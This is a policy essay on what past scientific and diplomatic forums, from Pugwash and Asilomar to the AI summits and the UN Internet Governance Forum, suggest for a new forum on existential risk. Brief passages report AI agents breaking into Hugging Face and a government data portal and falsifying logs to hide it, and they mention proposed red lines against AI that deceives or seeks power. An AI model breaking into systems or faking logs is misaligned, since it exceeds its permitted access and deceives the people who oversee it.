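The evidence is better for the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each superpower to two small missile-defence systems. American scientists feared that larger ones would fuel the arms race and reward whoever struck first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and can shoot down 200. A country that waits to be attacked will be hit by 800. If it strikes first and destroys 800 on the ground, its defences face only the remaining 200 and might stop them all.

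In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, Rani examines whether Soviet leaders got this argument from American scientists. Much of the evidence comes from the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who worked in Soviet archives.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| American scientists conclude that missile defences are destabilising | Good, but they reached this view independently of Pugwash |
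| They persuade Soviet scientists | Good for the head of the Soviet delegation, thin for others |
| Soviet scientists tell their leaders | They had the access, but little record survives of what they said |
| Leaders accept limits for this reason | Uncertain |

A forum can learn the most from the second step. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year. Two Americans who met him before and after credited the change to the informal meetings in between. The main conference had introduced the scientists to each other, but it did not give them enough time together to change anyone's mind.

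The case could fail at its last step. Soviet leaders wanted an arms-control success and may already have decided that missile defence would never work. If so, they gave up almost nothing by signing the treaty and would probably have signed it without the scientists' argument. Rani considers this about as likely as the alternative, that leaders still had hopes for the technology and needed the argument to give it up.

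That puts the chance that the scientists were decisive at about one half. The chance that Pugwash was decisive is lower, because some Soviet citizens came to oppose missile defences by reading American arguments and thinking for themselves. If, for illustration, there was a 70 per cent chance that the scientists would not have changed their minds without Pugwash, the figure falls to 35 per cent. Even a one in three chance of having brought about a major treaty would be a remarkable return on such a small budget.

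Other historians focus on what governments wanted. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes how the Nixon administration used the negotiations to pursue several aims, including an advantage over the Soviet Union. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers also used arms control to protect their joint dominance. These accounts fit Rani's view that the scientists had a chance because leaders were already interested, and they make it harder to believe that scientists could have persuaded uninterested leaders.

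In *Pugwash in the 21st Century*, Christiansen and Simonen (2025) call the organisation's effect on world politics "modest". Kraft and Sachse suggest looking beyond influence and treating its long life as a sign of usefulness. But a series of meetings can continue for decades because the participants enjoy them. Funders of a new forum should want better evidence. For example, each delegation could write a private note before each meeting on what it believes about the main question, and the secretariat could compare the notes a year later.

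### How the Asilomar agreement became rules

The biologists who met at Asilomar in February 1975 controlled their own experiments, whereas Pugwash scientists had to persuade the governments that controlled the weapons. Paul Berg, an American biochemist, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a common gut bacterium, but held off when colleagues objected. In July 1974 he and ten others published the letter that asked for a pause.

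The conference participants agreed to end the pause for most experiments, with stricter precautions for those that seemed more dangerous. The precautions included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and biological ones, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The participants agreed to keep postponing a few kinds of experiment, including work with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

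The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much American biomedical research, turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Laboratories that ignored them risked losing their grants. The guidelines did not bind companies that took no public money, although many said they would comply. Officials relaxed the rules over the following years as experiments continued without the feared accidents.

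Berg and his colleagues could turn an agreement among scientists into rules within about 16 months because one agency already controlled the funding. A forum cannot count on having such a funder. Private investors pay for most of the work on advanced AI, so a similar agreement among AI scientists would need a law, or a promise from each leading company.

Asilomar also shows what happens when a meeting leaves people out. Journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until it ended, but the people who lived near the laboratories were not included. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the higher-risk experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a panel of residents to review them. The panel listened to scientists on both sides for months, then recommended letting the work go ahead with some extra safeguards, which the city made law in 1977. The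 residents had no training in the subject and still reached a moderate conclusion, so Asilomar's organisers could probably have involved the public earlier without doing serious harm to the science.

Leaving out military uses was worse, and the Cambridge panel could do nothing about it. The treaty banning biological weapons took effect a month after the conference, and Soviet biologists came to Asilomar while their government was building up a secret weapons programme. Discussing military uses would not have exposed the programme, and might have kept the Soviet delegation at home. But the safeguards the conference agreed on were meant to prevent honest mistakes, and outsiders could easily assume they covered more.

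### AI scientists from China and the West

Pugwash appeals to people worried about AI. In a 2023 article, *AI's Pugwash Moment*, Slaughter and Chehadé called for a new version that would bring together scientists, philosophers and humanitarians from every continent and connect the many efforts already under way. Such a broad gathering would have more legitimacy than the original, but it would be harder to keep its discussions private.

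The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in October 2023, are smaller and closer to the original. Four well-known scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio from Canada, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang from China, and Stuart Russell from the University of California, Berkeley. FAR, an American non-profit research group, organised it with two partners. According to FAR's announcement, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety*, the meeting aimed to build a shared understanding of the risks and to inform talks between governments.

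Participants at a 2024 meeting in Beijing proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. Under the proposal, developers would not build systems that could copy or improve themselves without human involvement, seek power, deceive their creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.

The third meeting took place in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024. Its participants wanted each country to set up a safety authority that would register AI systems, and they wanted an international body to coordinate these authorities. They asked developers of the most capable systems to present a safety case, a structured argument that the chance of harm is low. They also proposed that funding for independent research eventually equal a third of spending on AI research and development.

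In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels called this the first consensus among leading scientists from East and West on common ground for regulating AI. Gardels co-founded the institute that hosted the meeting, and his claim is generous, since the group had already issued two joint statements. At a fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, participants warned that advanced systems might deceive the people responsible for them, and asked governments to agree on red lines that others could verify.

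Some participants have good access to officials. Portside's *A.I. Pioneers Call for Protections Against ‘Catastrophic Risks’* reports that the group briefed senior Chinese officials after the Beijing meeting. The Venice participants included Fu Ying, a former Chinese diplomat, and scientists from state-funded institutes that advise the Chinese government. This resembles the Soviet side of Pugwash, whose members had access to leaders but were also under state control.

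A briefing shows that scientists had access to officials, but not that they influenced them. Several of the proposals, such as registration and testing before release, were already circulating among governments and companies, so finding them in a later law would not show that they came from the dialogues. The dialogues could make their influence easier to trace by recording which proposals were new and which officials heard them first.

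The participants also know less about the latest work in their field than the physicists at Pugwash did. Companies now own many of the best test results. Gardels points out that the scientists who laid the technology's foundations no longer decide how fast to develop it. A forum on AI would therefore need company researchers who are free to describe unpublished results, as well as eminent professors.

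### Warning about mirror life early

Scientists had an unusual chance to discuss the danger of mirror bacteria before anyone could create them. Some of those who signed the December 2024 warning had once hoped to make mirror cells themselves. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards one and stopped when she understood the risk. Her change of mind is more convincing because it meant giving up her own work.

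Like the Asilomar organisers, the group did much of its checking before going public. It then published its reasoning at length, which let outsiders look for mistakes. Germany's biosafety committee could review the warning in 2025 only because the scientists had explained it. If they had briefed a few governments in secret, officials would have had to trust the scientists' judgement of the danger.

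Publishing the warning also alerted any malicious reader that mirror bacteria might make a weapon. This risk was easier to accept because mirror bacteria were still a long way from being built. Publishing a similar warning about something a skilled student could build next month would have called for much more caution.

Further meetings followed, including those at Asilomar in February 2025, in Paris that June and in Manchester that September. Much of the argument was about whether a ban should cover mirror ribosomes, which chemists could use to make medicines. Early warning makes such arguments less heated, because few careers or companies depend on the answer yet.

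### Non-attribution and information hazards

A forum needs to protect both its speakers and any information that could cause harm if it spread. A non-attribution rule protects only the speakers. Under this rule, a diplomat can admit that her government's position makes little sense and nobody may quote her by name, but her listeners are free to repeat what they learned. The rule therefore doesn't stop information hazards from spreading, and they are just as dangerous when nobody knows who revealed them.

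Non-attribution also fails in a small group. If only one AI company attends, a report that "a company" had trouble controlling a model identifies that company. The secretariat could leave out of the record any remark that fewer than three participants could plausibly have made.

The content itself is hard to keep secret once many people know it. Suppose each person who hears a secret has a 1 per cent chance of letting it slip, independently of the others. The chance of a leak is then about 10 per cent with 10 listeners, 20 per cent with 22, as at the first Pugwash conference, and 78 per cent with 150, as at Asilomar.

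These figures leave out participants who deliberately reported to their governments. Rani, citing Evangelista's research, says one Soviet participant in Pugwash was a KGB agent. A forum should assume that every government with a delegate in the room will learn everything said there. Confidentiality cannot keep an idea for a weapon from a state, but it can still keep dangerous details from criminals and terrorists, and frank remarks out of newspapers.

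Szilard faced these problems in real life before the Second World War, when he asked colleagues to stop publishing research on nuclear fission. Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, who later signed Russell's manifesto, published anyway. American physicists began to withhold papers in 1940. Two years later a young Soviet physicist, Georgii Flerov, noticed that the subject had vanished from American journals. He guessed the reason and urged Stalin to start work on a bomb.

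*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports one researcher's judgement that Szilard's success was limited or ambiguous at best. Soviet spies later penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its strict security. Ord concludes from this that the main ideas behind powerful AI would also leak, even from laboratories as closely guarded as Los Alamos.

Flerov's inference suggests that a forum should hold a closed session on each standing subject every year, even if there is little to say. If it closes its doors only when something alarming comes up, outsiders can tell that something has.

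### What to share with whom

The secretariat can sort material by what a listener needs to know to make a decision. A minister deciding whether to require screening of DNA orders needs to know roughly how often dangerous orders get through, but not which ones. The staff who repair the screening software need that detail, but they can get it from the tester without involving the forum.

| Who may have it | What they may have |
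|---|---|
| Everyone | Agenda, participants, funders, conclusions, main disagreements |
| All participants, without attribution | Reasons for mistrusting a rival, possible concessions, doubts about official policy |
| A small group of named experts | Summaries of unpublished test results, accidents and near misses |
| Nobody at the forum | Instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous, weapon designs, unrepaired security flaws, the files needed to run a restricted AI model |

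Two reviewers, one who knows the field and one who knows security, should screen each paper before it circulates. Authors should first send them a one-page outline without technical detail, because sending the full paper at that stage would spread information that the reviewers may decide to keep out. An author who disagrees with their decision could appeal to a third reviewer, but not to the whole meeting.

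The small group has to exist before anyone needs it. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to omit the methods from papers on the altered avian flu viruses. Public-health researchers with a good reason to see the methods would have received them privately, but officials had no working system for deciding who qualified. A WHO meeting in February 2012 concluded that they could not create one quickly enough. The board reversed itself in March after seeing revised papers, and both appeared in full within months.

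People can use some facts without seeing the evidence behind them. The Venice participants wanted research into ways for a state to check a developer's test results without learning the company's secrets. If such methods work, an inspector could confirm to the forum that a model had failed a test without revealing how to make it fail. Until then, the forum could ask an expert both sides trust to read the results and report only the conclusion.

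### When secrecy or openness has gone too far

The main benefit of meeting in private is candour. The head of the Soviet delegation would have found it much harder to change his mind about missile defence in front of journalists. Scientists could also suggest an idea such as the black boxes without committing their governments to it, and governments could see how the other side reacted.

When meetings are private, outsiders cannot correct mistakes or judge whether the participants deserve their influence. According to research on the early nuclear age cited by Hatz, secrecy can badly damage both an organisation's deliberations and the trust that cooperation requires. Pugwash's leaders kept such brief minutes, and did so much business by telephone, that historians struggle to tell what they achieved. Their discretion protected the participants but left Pugwash with less evidence of its achievements,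 which would have been its best defence against critics.

A forum has become too secretive if outsiders cannot find out who attended or who paid. Other warning signs are that the same people return every year, or that ministers justify a policy by citing a private discussion that nobody can check. It is also a bad sign if an expert gives a confident warning in private but refuses to repeat even its conclusion in public. The expert may have a good reason, but a second expert from another country should examine the evidence.

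Too much openness is easier to miss, because an open meeting looks healthy from outside. Delegates read prepared statements their governments have already published. Companies send public-relations staff instead of researchers, and nobody admits to an accident or changes position. A secretariat could test for this by asking participants, anonymously, whether they heard anything they could not have read beforehand. If most say no for two years running, the forum should move time from its plenary sessions to small closed ones. It should do the opposite if participants keep learning things that would be safe to publish but never reach anyone else.

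Releasing records after a delay can recover some of what is lost through secrecy. The secretariat could seal the full minutes and release them after 15 years, except for passages that two reviewers still considered dangerous. Some participants would speak less freely, and those from authoritarian states might have good reason to fear even a delayed record. The forum could let them speak off the record, provided that the secretariat recorded in the minutes how often this happened.

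## Learning from summits of governments and companies

The scientists who met at Pugwash had to hope that people in power would listen. Governments and company heads can carry out what they agree, and they have held four international summits on AI since 2023. The summits have no permanent secretariat. Each host government sets the agenda, invites the guests and leads the drafting before another country takes over. The results give some idea of what a recurring meeting can do without its own staff.

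### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and devoted it to the most advanced, or "frontier", AI systems. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that referred to "serious, even catastrophic, harm". On the second day a smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, agreed that governments should help test new models before release.

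South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit in Seoul in May 2024. The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed one declaration, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement. The ministers singled out the dangers of AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons and AI that evades human control. They hoped to have proposals by the next summit for the thresholds at which such risks become severe. China took part in the talks but did not sign.

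Governments adopted no such thresholds at the Paris summit in February 2025. About 60 countries, this time including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. The British government, by contrast, complained that the statement did too little on national security and lacked practical detail about global governance.

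India's summit in New Delhi in February 2026 drew the most signatures, from 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States, China and Britain. The signatories endorsed voluntary projects, such as a shared collection of tools for making AI trustworthy. Companies separately promised to publish aggregate data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. Switzerland will host the next summit in 2027.

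| Summit | Signatories | Notable absences | Main promises | Catastrophic risk in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None of the leading AI powers | Joint research on frontier risks, more summits | The main subject |
| Seoul, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU (ministers) | China | Proposals for risk thresholds | A large part |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60 countries | United States, Britain | Wider access, sustainable AI | None, apart from praise for the earlier summits |
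| New Delhi, 2026 | 88 countries and organisations | None of the leading AI powers | Voluntary projects on access, skills and trust | None |

The number of signatories roughly tripled while catastrophic risk disappeared from the text. Four meetings are too few to prove that one caused the other, but a link is plausible, because governments that disagree about the danger can still sign a text that leaves it out. The American signature at New Delhi is therefore weak evidence that the United States had changed its position since Paris.

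Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected the summits to take place every six to twelve months and coordinate national rules. He thought governments could use them to develop common safeguards, which an international agency would later monitor. The gaps between summits have since widened from about six months to nine and then twelve, and no host after Seoul has taken up the safeguards.

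### How the host changes the agenda

The summits have drifted away from their initial focus on safety, as their names show. Britain held an "AI Safety Summit", France an "AI Action Summit" and India an "AI Impact Summit". Before the French summit, Seoul had added innovation and inclusion to safety as official goals. France organised its preparations around five themes, one of which was trust in AI, and used the summit to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI. India had seven working groups, including one on safe and trusted AI.

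Each choice made sense for the host. Britain had few frontier companies but many safety researchers, and wanted to lead on safety. France had Mistral AI, a national champion, and hoped to attract data centres. India spoke for countries that buy AI rather than build it, whose governments worry at least as much about being left behind as about losing control of the technology. Rotating the host can correct an agenda that is too narrow, but nobody was responsible for keeping the old promises on the agenda while the new host added its own.

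The projects that lasted from the early AI summits had staff and a budget outside the summits. Britain paid officials to run its AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, and to support the International AI Safety Report, which scientists have continued to update. The ministers' plan for common risk thresholds had no such staff or budget, and it lapsed within nine months.

A forum's charter could set part of each meeting's programme and leave the rest to the host. If the charter reserved half of each meeting for follow-up on earlier promises, a host that wanted to talk about investment could do so in the other half. A host would find it hard to drop the follow-up quietly, because it would have to ask the other members to amend the charter.

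### Whether companies kept their Seoul promises

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul, and four more joined later. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, setting out the level at which it would consider risks intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model that it could not keep below that level.

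In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, counted frameworks from twelve of the twenty companies. It counted the same twelve in December. The deadline seems to have worked on companies that were willing to meet it. The other eight, including the Chinese signatories, faced few consequences, and no summit official was responsible for asking them why they had missed it.

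Publishing a framework is also easier than committing to specific limits. SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded the twelve documents against 65 criteria, and the best scored only about a third of the marks. Hardly any company had specified the level of capability at which it would pause development. Without that threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has broken its promise to stop.

Checking how a company behaves is harder than checking whether it has published a framework. OpenAI published its framework on time, but VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes how, in 2026, nearly 700 agents built with its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide this by falsifying logs. The break-in does not by itself prove that OpenAI violated the Seoul text, which is loose enough to allow argument, but it does mean that the number of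 published frameworks is a poor measure of safety.

The Seoul commitments may also have made it easier to pass a California law that has required large AI developers to publish similar frameworks since January 2026. Lawmakers could draw on documents that companies had already written, and a company that had published one voluntarily could hardly claim that the task was impossible. Some companies had frameworks before Seoul, though, so any such effect was only partly due to the summit.

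The Swiss hosts could repair some of the damage with little effort by inviting all twenty companies to answer the same few questions in public, such as which models they had tested, whether any had crossed a threshold, and what they did in response. The hosts could also leave an empty chair for each company that declined.

### What the Nuclear Security Summits achieved

Follow-up was better in an older series of summits, on nuclear security. In April 2009 President Barack Obama announced an effort to secure the world's vulnerable nuclear material within four years, so that terrorists could not get enough for a bomb. Leaders from 47 countries came to Washington a year later. They met again in Seoul in 2012, in The Hague in 2014 and in Washington in 2016.

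The communiqués needed everyone's agreement and were fairly bland. The useful work went into separate national promises, which diplomats called "house gifts". A country would arrive with something it had decided to do, such as converting a research reactor to fuel that cannot be used in a bomb. From 2012, groups of countries also brought joint promises, or "gift baskets", which others could join later, so a reluctant country could not weaken what the others wanted to do.

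At the 2010 summit, Ukraine's government promised to give up all its highly enriched uranium by the next one. The last of 234 kilograms left for Russia in March 2012, days before leaders gathered in Seoul for that summit. The promise had a quantity and a date, so other governments could check whether Ukraine had met it.

The White House counted more than 260 national promises from the first three summits and said governments had carried out over three-quarters of them. Obama reported in 2016 that countries had removed or secured more than 3.8 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, enough for over 150 weapons, from more than 50 sites in 30 countries. Fourteen countries and Taiwan had got rid of all their highly enriched uranium and plutonium.

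The world had roughly 1,850 tonnes of such material, so the summits dealt with about 0.2 per cent of it. Most of the remainder was in military stocks, which the summits largely did not address. But the risk depends on security as well as weight. A weapon needs about 25 kilograms, so a poorly guarded research reactor with 30 kilograms could matter more to a terrorist than hundreds of tonnes inside a military base.

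The summits also did not cause every removal. The United States had been paying to bring such material home since well before 2010, and a leader choosing a gift would naturally pick something that officials already planned to do. But even if two-thirds of the fulfilled promises would have been kept anyway, about 65 would still have depended on the summit. And when a removal was already coming, the next meeting gave officials a deadline, as it did in Ukraine.

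The method also depended on how states got along outside the summits. Belarus agreed in 2010 to give up its highly enriched uranium, then suspended the plan in 2011 after the United States imposed sanctions on it for other reasons. Russia took back much of the Soviet-made material from other countries and attended the first three summits. In late 2014, after its annexation of Crimea had badly damaged relations with the West, it announced that it would not attend the fourth. It objected that the hosts had special privileges and that a limited group of states was trying to give instructions to international organisations. The fourth summit took place in 2016 without Russia, which held the largest stock of weapons-usable material.

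The series ended that year largely because Obama had never meant it to be permanent. Leaders have little time, and he wanted existing bodies to take over. The participants adopted action plans for five of these bodies, including the UN, the International Atomic Energy Agency and Interpol, and set up a contact group of officials. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which grades countries on nuclear security, found in 2020 that progress had slowed significantly. Some slowing was likely anyway, since governments had removed the easiest material first, but it probably also slowed because there was no longer a leaders' summit to serve as a deadline.

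These summits had no permanent secretariat either. One government stayed committed to a single narrow aim for six years, and national officials, known as sherpas, met several times between summits. This kept the agenda steady as the summits moved from Washington to Seoul to The Hague. A forum could borrow the sherpas and the separate promises, but it should not count on finding another president to sustain the effort.

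The AI summits have copied the practice of making pledges, but not of measuring the results. A pledge to remove uranium from a country can be checked by measuring how much has left. An AI company can publish a safety framework, follow it and still release something dangerous, because the framework may be weak. The closest AI equivalents to the uranium pledges would be smaller and duller than the pledges made so far, for instance "We will give two named institutes access to every frontier model for 30 days before release".

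### Company heads at Évian and a new body in Shanghai

The G7, a group of rich democracies, tried a more direct approach in June 2026, when France invited the heads of AI companies to the leaders' summit at Évian. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) calls the move unprecedented and lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and Mistral AI among the companies. The executives met the leaders over a working lunch to discuss regulation, networks and infrastructure.

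Bringing together the people who can decide what to build and when to release it was an achievement, but turning the lunch into commitments was harder. The leaders' nine declarations included one on protecting children online, while the wider AI discussions were mostly about supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information on incidents. The leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 scheme under which developers report on their safety practices, although officials had updated it the month before. At Seoul, the companies had at least signed a document with a deadline.

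The guest list also shows how much a host can shape a meeting through its invitations. France included its own Mistral AI, and Tanner and colleagues list only American and European companies, apart from some start-ups they don't name. A standing forum would do better to publish a criterion for invitations, such as the computing power used to train a company's largest model, and apply it to everyone.

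China is building a permanent body instead. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it at a conference in Shanghai, where it is to have its headquarters, at least provisionally. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for countries to cooperate on innovation, so catastrophic risk is unlikely to be its main focus.

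A permanent headquarters would solve the problem of forgetful hosts, but it would also give one host lasting influence over the staff and the agenda. Governments that distrust Beijing may therefore stay out. The United States has meanwhile formed its own group, Pax Silica, to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare minerals. It reached 24 signatories in June. Tanner and colleagues think the two powers are moving further apart in how they organise international cooperation on AI. Neither group seems likely to be a place where American and Chinese officials would discuss their concerns with each other.

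### The dialogue between the United States and China

China and the United States opened a separate channel in September 2026 by holding a first dialogue on AI as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When President Xi Jinping then visited Washington, he and President Trump agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a line of communication for AI incidents. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the next round would take place in November.

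The incident line addresses the problem of how one government can reassure the other after an AI incident. If an AI agent from one country broke into a power station in the other, officials there might take it for a deliberate attack. A researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* pointed out that it is unclear how either government would convince the other that the break-in was not deliberate. Both gain from being believed, because neither wants a war over a runaway program.

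But a telephone line is of little use until both sides know when to use it. An investor quoted in the same article asked whether an "incident" would cover a stolen model, an intrusion by an AI system or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. Paul Triolo, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy interviewed by VOA, said each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, because it cannot share information it does not have. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which reviewed public information on 24 countries, found that fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

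玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state television, raised similar points in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It expected the November round to cover how to classify risks and how quickly each side must report an incident. It also wanted some consequence for a government that failed to report. Because the two rivals have so far agreed only to talk, that would be a large step.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for Washington, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. His wording varied. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he speaks at one point of "any military decisions" and at another of launching a "major military operation". The narrower version would let a machine choose individual targets once a human had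 ordered the operation. No written statement settles which he meant, since VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appeared in none. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

It is unclear whether the promised November round took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, said that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article of 24 November, still described it as upcoming. News searches from 26 November onwards found no report of a meeting, though the two sides may have met quietly.

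The dialogue is exposed to every quarrel over trade, a weakness that a stand-alone forum would not share. It began inside trade talks, and its leaders, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, also negotiate over tariffs, which gives them authority that many AI envoys lack. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The leaders still met and promised more cooperation on AI, so the dialogue has survived one such quarrel.

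### A small group or every country

The case for a small group starts from how few people make the decisions. Tanner and colleagues report that the UN's scientific panel on AI found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. Belfield argued in 2024 that governments could focus on five to ten companies. He noted that many steps in the supply chain for AI chips have only one to three suppliers, fewer than there are for the goods that nuclear exporters control. If those companies and their two home governments agreed on a limit, the absence of 180 other countries would matter little at first.

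Small groups can also include states that reject larger ones. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that, in the same week, he said he and Xi both wanted regulations. Whatever he meant, he was evidently more comfortable discussing limits with one rival than with the whole world. A company is also more likely to describe a frightening test result to a dozen people than to 193 delegations.

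The advantage may not last. Belfield assumes that the most capable systems will keep needing enormous amounts of computing power, and he says that big improvements in methods would weaken his argument. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A system that took 10²⁶ operations to train, the level at which several governments planned extra scrutiny in 2024, would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ four years later. That is roughly a sixteenth of what Belfield says OpenAI used for GPT-4, so a great many organisations could afford it. Restraint among today's leaders would have gained a few years, and the group would need a way to bring in the newcomers.

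A small group also leaves out people who get hurt. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into websites that included an Australian government data portal. A hotline between Washington and Beijing would not have warned the Australian government. Excluded governments may also set up or join rival bodies. Russia's complaint about the nuclear summits shows how easily a state can cite a meeting's narrowness as a reason to leave, even when its real motives are different.

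Universal membership resolves these objections, but it does not make a meeting useful. Almost everyone attended the New Delhi summit, but it required very little of them. A poor country's delegate who raises access to AI is doing her job, and she may represent far more people than the companies do. But if every subject has an equal claim on two days of speeches, a government can easily avoid discussing its own laboratories.

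The nuclear summits suggest choosing participants by whose conduct has to change, rather than by how large the meeting should be. A meeting of the five largest nuclear powers could not have emptied Ukraine's research reactors. About 50 countries covered most of the places where a thief might look for nuclear material, so the summits did not need all 193 UN members. Under the same rule, the subjects proposed earlier for a broad forum need different participants. Plans for feeding people after a loss of sunlight need every country, since all of them grow or import food. Work on AI and pathogens needs the main developers, the companies that sell synthetic DNA and their governments. Work on a danger like mirror life needs every country with a laboratory that could pursue it.

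The forum should be open to all states, and its small working groups should have a published test for membership. A developer whose models passed a stated level of capability would qualify, and so would its home government. A country harmed by an incident would get a seat while the group examined that incident, a rule that would have given Australia a seat. The groups could meet privately but would have to tell the full membership what they had agreed and who had refused.

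Poorer countries may object that this arrangement makes them wait to join the working groups, and the leading powers may prefer to talk among themselves, without having to report to other countries. If the United States and China refuse to send anyone with authority, the working group on AI will be nearly worthless, however fair its rules. In that case the founders should start with the other two subjects, which depend less on those two governments, and keep seats open for them.

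## Learning from the United Nations' open forums

The United Nations runs two recurring meetings on technology policy that are open to any country and to companies, academics and campaigners. The Internet Governance Forum has met every year since 2006, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance met for the first time in July 2026. Neither can make binding rules, so they are the nearest existing models for an open forum on existential risk.

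### How the Internet Governance Forum works

The forum began as a compromise. ICANN, an American non-profit, coordinated the internet's names and addresses under a contract with the US government. At a UN summit that ended in Tunis in November 2005, several governments wanted an international body to take over, but the United States refused. The two sides agreed to keep discussing internet policy at a new forum, which the Secretary-General would convene.

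The Tunis Agenda, one of the summit's final documents, gives the forum no power to supervise anyone and no part in running the internet. The forum may make recommendations, but participants have generally avoided negotiating them, because a dispute over wording could take up the whole meeting. Instead, the organisers publish reports and short "messages" on the discussions.

An advisory group of about 40 people plans the programme and chooses sessions from proposals that anyone can submit. The Secretary-General appoints its members from governments, companies, civil society and the technical organisations that keep the internet running. A host government therefore cannot rewrite the agenda alone, as hosts of the AI summits have done.

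Funding has been the weak point. The host country pays for most of the annual meeting, and the small secretariat has depended on voluntary contributions to a trust fund. If a few donors lost interest, the staff could shrink without any government voting to cut it.

### A talking shop and its defenders

Critics call the forum a talking shop, and the way the original quarrel ended partly supports them. The US government let its contract with ICANN expire in October 2016, on terms that American officials and ICANN's participants had worked out over the previous two years, mostly in other meetings. The forum had debated the subject for a decade and may have eased tensions, but it did not make the decision.

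Defenders reply that people speak more freely when they are not negotiating a text, and that governments which might have walked out of formal talks have kept attending. They also credit the forum's workshops with encouraging developing countries to build internet exchange points, where local networks swap traffic directly instead of paying to send it abroad and back. That claim is hard to test because engineers were promoting exchange points anyway.

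The best evidence that people value the format is that they have copied it. The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) reports more than 170 national, regional and youth forums, covering a majority of member states. Nobody had to start one, and each takes time and money to run. But as with Pugwash, a meeting can be popular with its participants and still have little influence on anyone else.

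The internet also kept working while governments argued about who should oversee it. A forum on existential risk could not assume that delay would be harmless, because some of the dangers it discussed would grow while governments argued.

### Twenty years to become permanent

The forum started with a temporary mandate, which governments renewed in 2010 and 2015, according to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*. On 17 December 2025 the General Assembly made it a permanent forum of the United Nations. Ermert's *Internet Governance* reports that the final session was remarkably short. The negotiations over the wider text took longer. Afnic, which manages France's .fr addresses, reports that a compromise draft ran into trouble a few days before the deadline, until the Assembly's president stepped in. Governments then adopted the text without a vote.

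The UN General Assembly also decided that the secretariat should stay in the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, with "appropriate staffing and resources". It did not specify the cost or who would pay. Instead, it invited the Secretary-General to propose sustainable funding for the forum by the end of the Assembly's session in September 2026. A forum with a permanent mandate can still run short of staff.

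Other changes respond to the complaint that the forum is a talking shop. The forum is to send its results to relevant UN bodies, which should take them into account but remain free not to act on them. It is also to report each year on how it is improving its methods, and to organise a dialogue among governments in which the other participants take part.

### The Global Dialogue's terms

Governments promised a dialogue on AI in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted at the Summit of the Future in September 2024. Spain and Costa Rica then led many months of negotiations on the details, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution, 79/325, by consensus on 26 August 2025. The resolution created both the Dialogue and the scientific panel on AI, which is to present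 its annual report at the Dialogue.

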